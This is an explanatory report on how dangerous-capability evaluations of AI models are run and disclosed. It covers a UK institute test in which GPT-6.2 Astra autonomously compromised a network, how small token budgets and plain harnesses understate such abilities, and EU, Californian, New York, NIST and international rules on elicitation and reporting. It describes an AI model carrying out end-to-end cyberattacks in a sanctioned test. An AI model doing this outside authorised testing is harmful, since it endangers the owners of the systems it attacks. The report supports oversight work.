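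A test with a lower token limit could easily have given false reassurance. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, and the fastest cost about $50, or around 22 million tokens at the same price per token. A limit of 10 million tokens would probably have stopped every run before it succeeded, and the institute might have reported that GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't compromise the network.

Twelve successes in 12 runs give a Wilson interval from 76% to 100%. If the interrupted run counts as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's rate is 11 in 12, with an interval from 65% to 99%. All the runs targeted Zero Energy, so these intervals apply only to further runs on that target, and the sample size for networks in general is one.

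OpenAI rates both models at its highest cyber risk level, Critical. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute believes its results support the Critical rating. The results are strong evidence against ruling the capability out, but weaker evidence that the models fully meet the definition, because the setup error let them skip the first stage of the attack and nobody was defending the network.

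## What laws, codes and company policies require to be disclosed

Test results can lead to decisions, as with OpenAI's Critical rating for the Astra models. A developer's safety policy sets capability thresholds in advance, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards before release. A developer that has signed the European Union's code of practice also reports its tests to a regulator, and must hold the model back for as long as the developer considers the risk unacceptable.

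Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of 80 hacking tasks. It could test an invented model, Rowan 3, in any of these ways:

| Test | Harness | Tokens per task | Tasks solved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minimal | 5 million | 29 (36%) | Below the threshold |
| B | Minimal | 50 million | 37 (46%) | Below the threshold |
| C | Tuned for hacking | 50 million | 46 (58%) | Above the threshold |

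The model is the same in every test, but only test C stops the company from releasing it with ordinary safeguards. If the company publishes just a score and a verdict, outsiders can't tell which test it ran.

The company could add a safety margin and act on any score above 40%. That would flag the model in test B but not in test A, where the small budget and plain harness together lowered its score by 21 points. A margin only works if it is larger than the amount by which the test understates the model's ability. Test B's score also varies by chance, and a single run of 80 tasks gives it a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 57%, which includes the threshold.

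### How company policies define the tested system

Developers choose their own thresholds and decide whether each applies to a model alone or to a model with tools and a harness. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agentic systems as well as models if they substantially advance what AI can do. It calls for tests at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

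Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2024, sets thresholds for models and requires testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, further training and expert prompts. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds for models, and aims to test them with suitable scaffolding so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build.

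Under all three policies, therefore, the bare-model score is not an acceptable measure of risk. OpenAI's wording is the strictest, because a developer can "consider" an attacker's harness without building one. By OpenAI's standard, test A would be inadequate if the company already had the harness from test C. But none of these versions sets a token budget or a number of attempts, or commits the company to publishing its harness.

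CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that almost no developers had defined what level of risk is acceptable. A company that hasn't set this threshold can decide what a score means after seeing it.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Act gives little detail about how to test, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers dangerous capabilities.

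Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation, for example by adjusting the scaffolding, the tools and the computing power used during the test. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and they must match the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolding and tools. If criminals could build the harness from test C, a company that relied on test A would break this commitment.

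One of the chapter's opening recitals explains why a code about models also covers harnesses. It states that the chapter applies to models (M in the scoring formula) and not to AI systems, but that risk assessments should take into account the software around a model (H) and the computing available when it runs (b), as far as developers can foresee them.

The chapter also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Its glossary suggests showing this through large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and disclosure of the test environment. Evaluation teams need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. These provisions address many of the faults that auditors have found in cybersecurity benchmarks,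 but they set no minimum number of runs or tokens. The developer decides what counts as state of the art, although the regulator can later disagree.

Lighter evaluations, such as automated tests during training, don't have to follow Appendix 3, which is reasonable because a full evaluation at every stage would be very slow. But their results help determine whether the developer starts a full assessment, so a weak harness could delay that assessment. The risk is limited because every model needs a full assessment before it goes on the market, unless an earlier one still applies. Developers also have to reassess a released model if, for instance, new tools or more computing power materially change its capabilities and undermine the original case for releasing it.

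A second exemption depends on benchmark scores. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an already accepted model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The new model then doesn't need an outside evaluation or a public summary. If the older model scored 50% in a tuned harness and the new one scores 48% in a minimal harness, the new model would meet the score condition even though it may well be more capable. The elicitation rules and a required safety margin should prevent this, but the chapter doesn't explicitly require the same harness and budget for both models.

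### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Developers that sign the code send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This is separate from the model report that a company publishes at launch.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How the developer ran, scored and elicited each relevant evaluation | No specific requirement |
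| Results | All relevant results, compared across model versions and test settings | A high-level description of the risk assessment |
| Raw outputs | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | No requirement |
| Redactions | Only where national security law requires them | To protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| When it applies | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk |

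Five samples are enough to reveal a fault that ruins most answers, such as output that stops at the first line break. If a fault affects only 5% of attempts, five random samples have a 23% chance of including an affected one. The AI Office would have to suspect a problem and ask for more samples.

CSET criticises the limited publication because it greatly reduces public scrutiny. That criticism seems right for test conditions, because knowing the token budget or number of attempts seldom helps an attacker. Yet a developer can leave both out of its public summary. The regulator receives much more information than readers of a typical launch document do.

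### Legal force and enforcement

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are mandatory. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the law, while other developers must prove compliance another way. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

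The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers, which include demanding documents, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The safety questions covered independent external evaluations, among other subjects (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s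 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Such requests are a preliminary step before formal proceedings.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test a model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request any access that suits the evaluation, even access the developer's own employees don't have. This can include the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the service, which matters because a slow connection can lower a score when time is limited. It can have the developer switch off logging so that the developer doesn't see the test questions.

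These powers offer the best check on an unstated harness or budget, because the Commission could run Rowan 3 under all three sets of conditions. It would need enough staff to do this often. When the code came out, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part.

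The law lets the developer choose the tests, harness, budget and number of runs, and doesn't specifically require it to disclose those choices. A company could therefore publish the result of test A without mentioning the 5 million tokens. SB 53 does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to a company that knew about test C and published only test A. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so ordinary under-elicitation probably wouldn't violate it.

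The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure. California's SB 53 has no comparable rule. In practice, this detail would have included most of the conditions in the formula. Developers would have had to keep these records, but not publish them in full. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53.

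Federal testing of models' hacking abilities is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework for it in August 2026. One Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would make federal testing compulsory. The Department of Energy would run the programme, and developers would have to provide code, weights and other material on request. The government could then set the test conditions and would depend less on what companies disclose. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

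### NIST's draft and the Princeton comments

The United States also has detailed official guidance on reporting, but nobody has to follow it. NIST released the draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, and covers three stages:

1. Define the objective and choose benchmarks that suit it.
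2. Design the test procedure, write the code, run the evaluation and look for bugs.
3. Analyse the results statistically, share details and data, and qualify any claims.

The draft asks evaluators to document their procedure's settings and report uncertainty. It also suggests they consider publishing results for each task alongside the average, which would make paired comparisons possible. It lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

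In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers supported this structure but wanted reliability to count as much as accuracy. They had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers, who used five runs per task, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also recommend reporting how much each task's result varies and warning readers that a single run doesn't show that a capability is reliable.

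Whether repeated runs should be compulsory depends on the purpose of the test. They matter more for deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised than for estimating average accuracy, where the money may be better spent on additional tasks. The researchers' point about transcripts applies more widely. On τ-bench, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, which an accuracy score would not have shown.

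NIST appears not to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 as of early December 2026. In November it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice seeking comments until 22 February on another draft, which covers a related subject. Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

### The international best-practice document

In July 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK. The document is meant for outside evaluators and builds on NIST's draft, which it still cites in draft form.

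It asks them to document many of the conditions that reports tend to omit: the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the provider, whether safeguards were on, the number of trials and how trials combine into a score. They should also keep full logs and record the exact version of the test code.

The document states that grading should always be the same when models are compared. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. The case for native harnesses is similar.

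Evaluators should also tune their prompts on different tasks from those they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final test. This removes the advantage of trying many configurations and reporting the luckiest, but it makes the score less precise. A 500-task benchmark would have only 100 to 150 tasks left for the final test, which would raise the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.0. For a benchmark of that size, a small tuning set would often be better.

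The main gap is that it does not cover agentic evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers elsewhere for advice on designing harnesses and sandboxes, which matter most in tests of hacking and autonomous work. It also does not cover how to interpret results, including how close to a threshold a score can be before a developer should act.

### Evidence that only an evaluator can see

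Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. A transcript of a successful cyberattack could help criminals, and details of training methods could help competitors. Developers can instead show the evidence to an outside evaluator who publishes a conclusion.

Suppose an evaluator uses internal data from a developer to estimate how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Before the evaluator publishes its report, the developer redacts the most informative evidence because it could help competitors move faster.

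That reason is plausible, because evidence about what speeds up AI research may also show rivals how to do it. But because of the redaction, readers can't check whether the evidence supports the evaluator's conclusion, so they have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence.

The case for secrecy here is much stronger than the case for withholding the token budget of an ordinary test. A developer can make redactions easier to assess by describing what it removed and why, as SB 53 requires for the documents it covers. The evaluator could say whether it agrees with each redaction and whether the missing material would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

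### Double-blind tests

In an ordinary external test, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them, or the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights. Contracts and a promise not to log the questions reduce the risk of recording, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to honor them.

Google DeepMind has tried to remove the need for that trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model, run with Singapore's AI safety institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The model answers the questions inside a secure computing environment on Google's cloud. Google can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights, and both can confirm this through cryptographic checks.

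Such a test gives good evidence that the developer did not use the evaluation to obtain the questions and train later models on them. It can't rule out that similar questions were already in the training data, or show that the evaluator used a good harness or a large enough budget. Rowan 3 would get the same misleading 36% on Test A inside a secure environment as outside it. The evaluator also needs a way to confirm that the model in the environment is the one customers use, for example by comparing digests of the weights.

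NIST started a related programme in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that developers can submit models for testing on hidden datasets using the same metrics for every model. The first tests cover models that process images and text on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Using the same metrics makes the results easier to compare than those from separate private tests, but developers have to trust NIST with their models.
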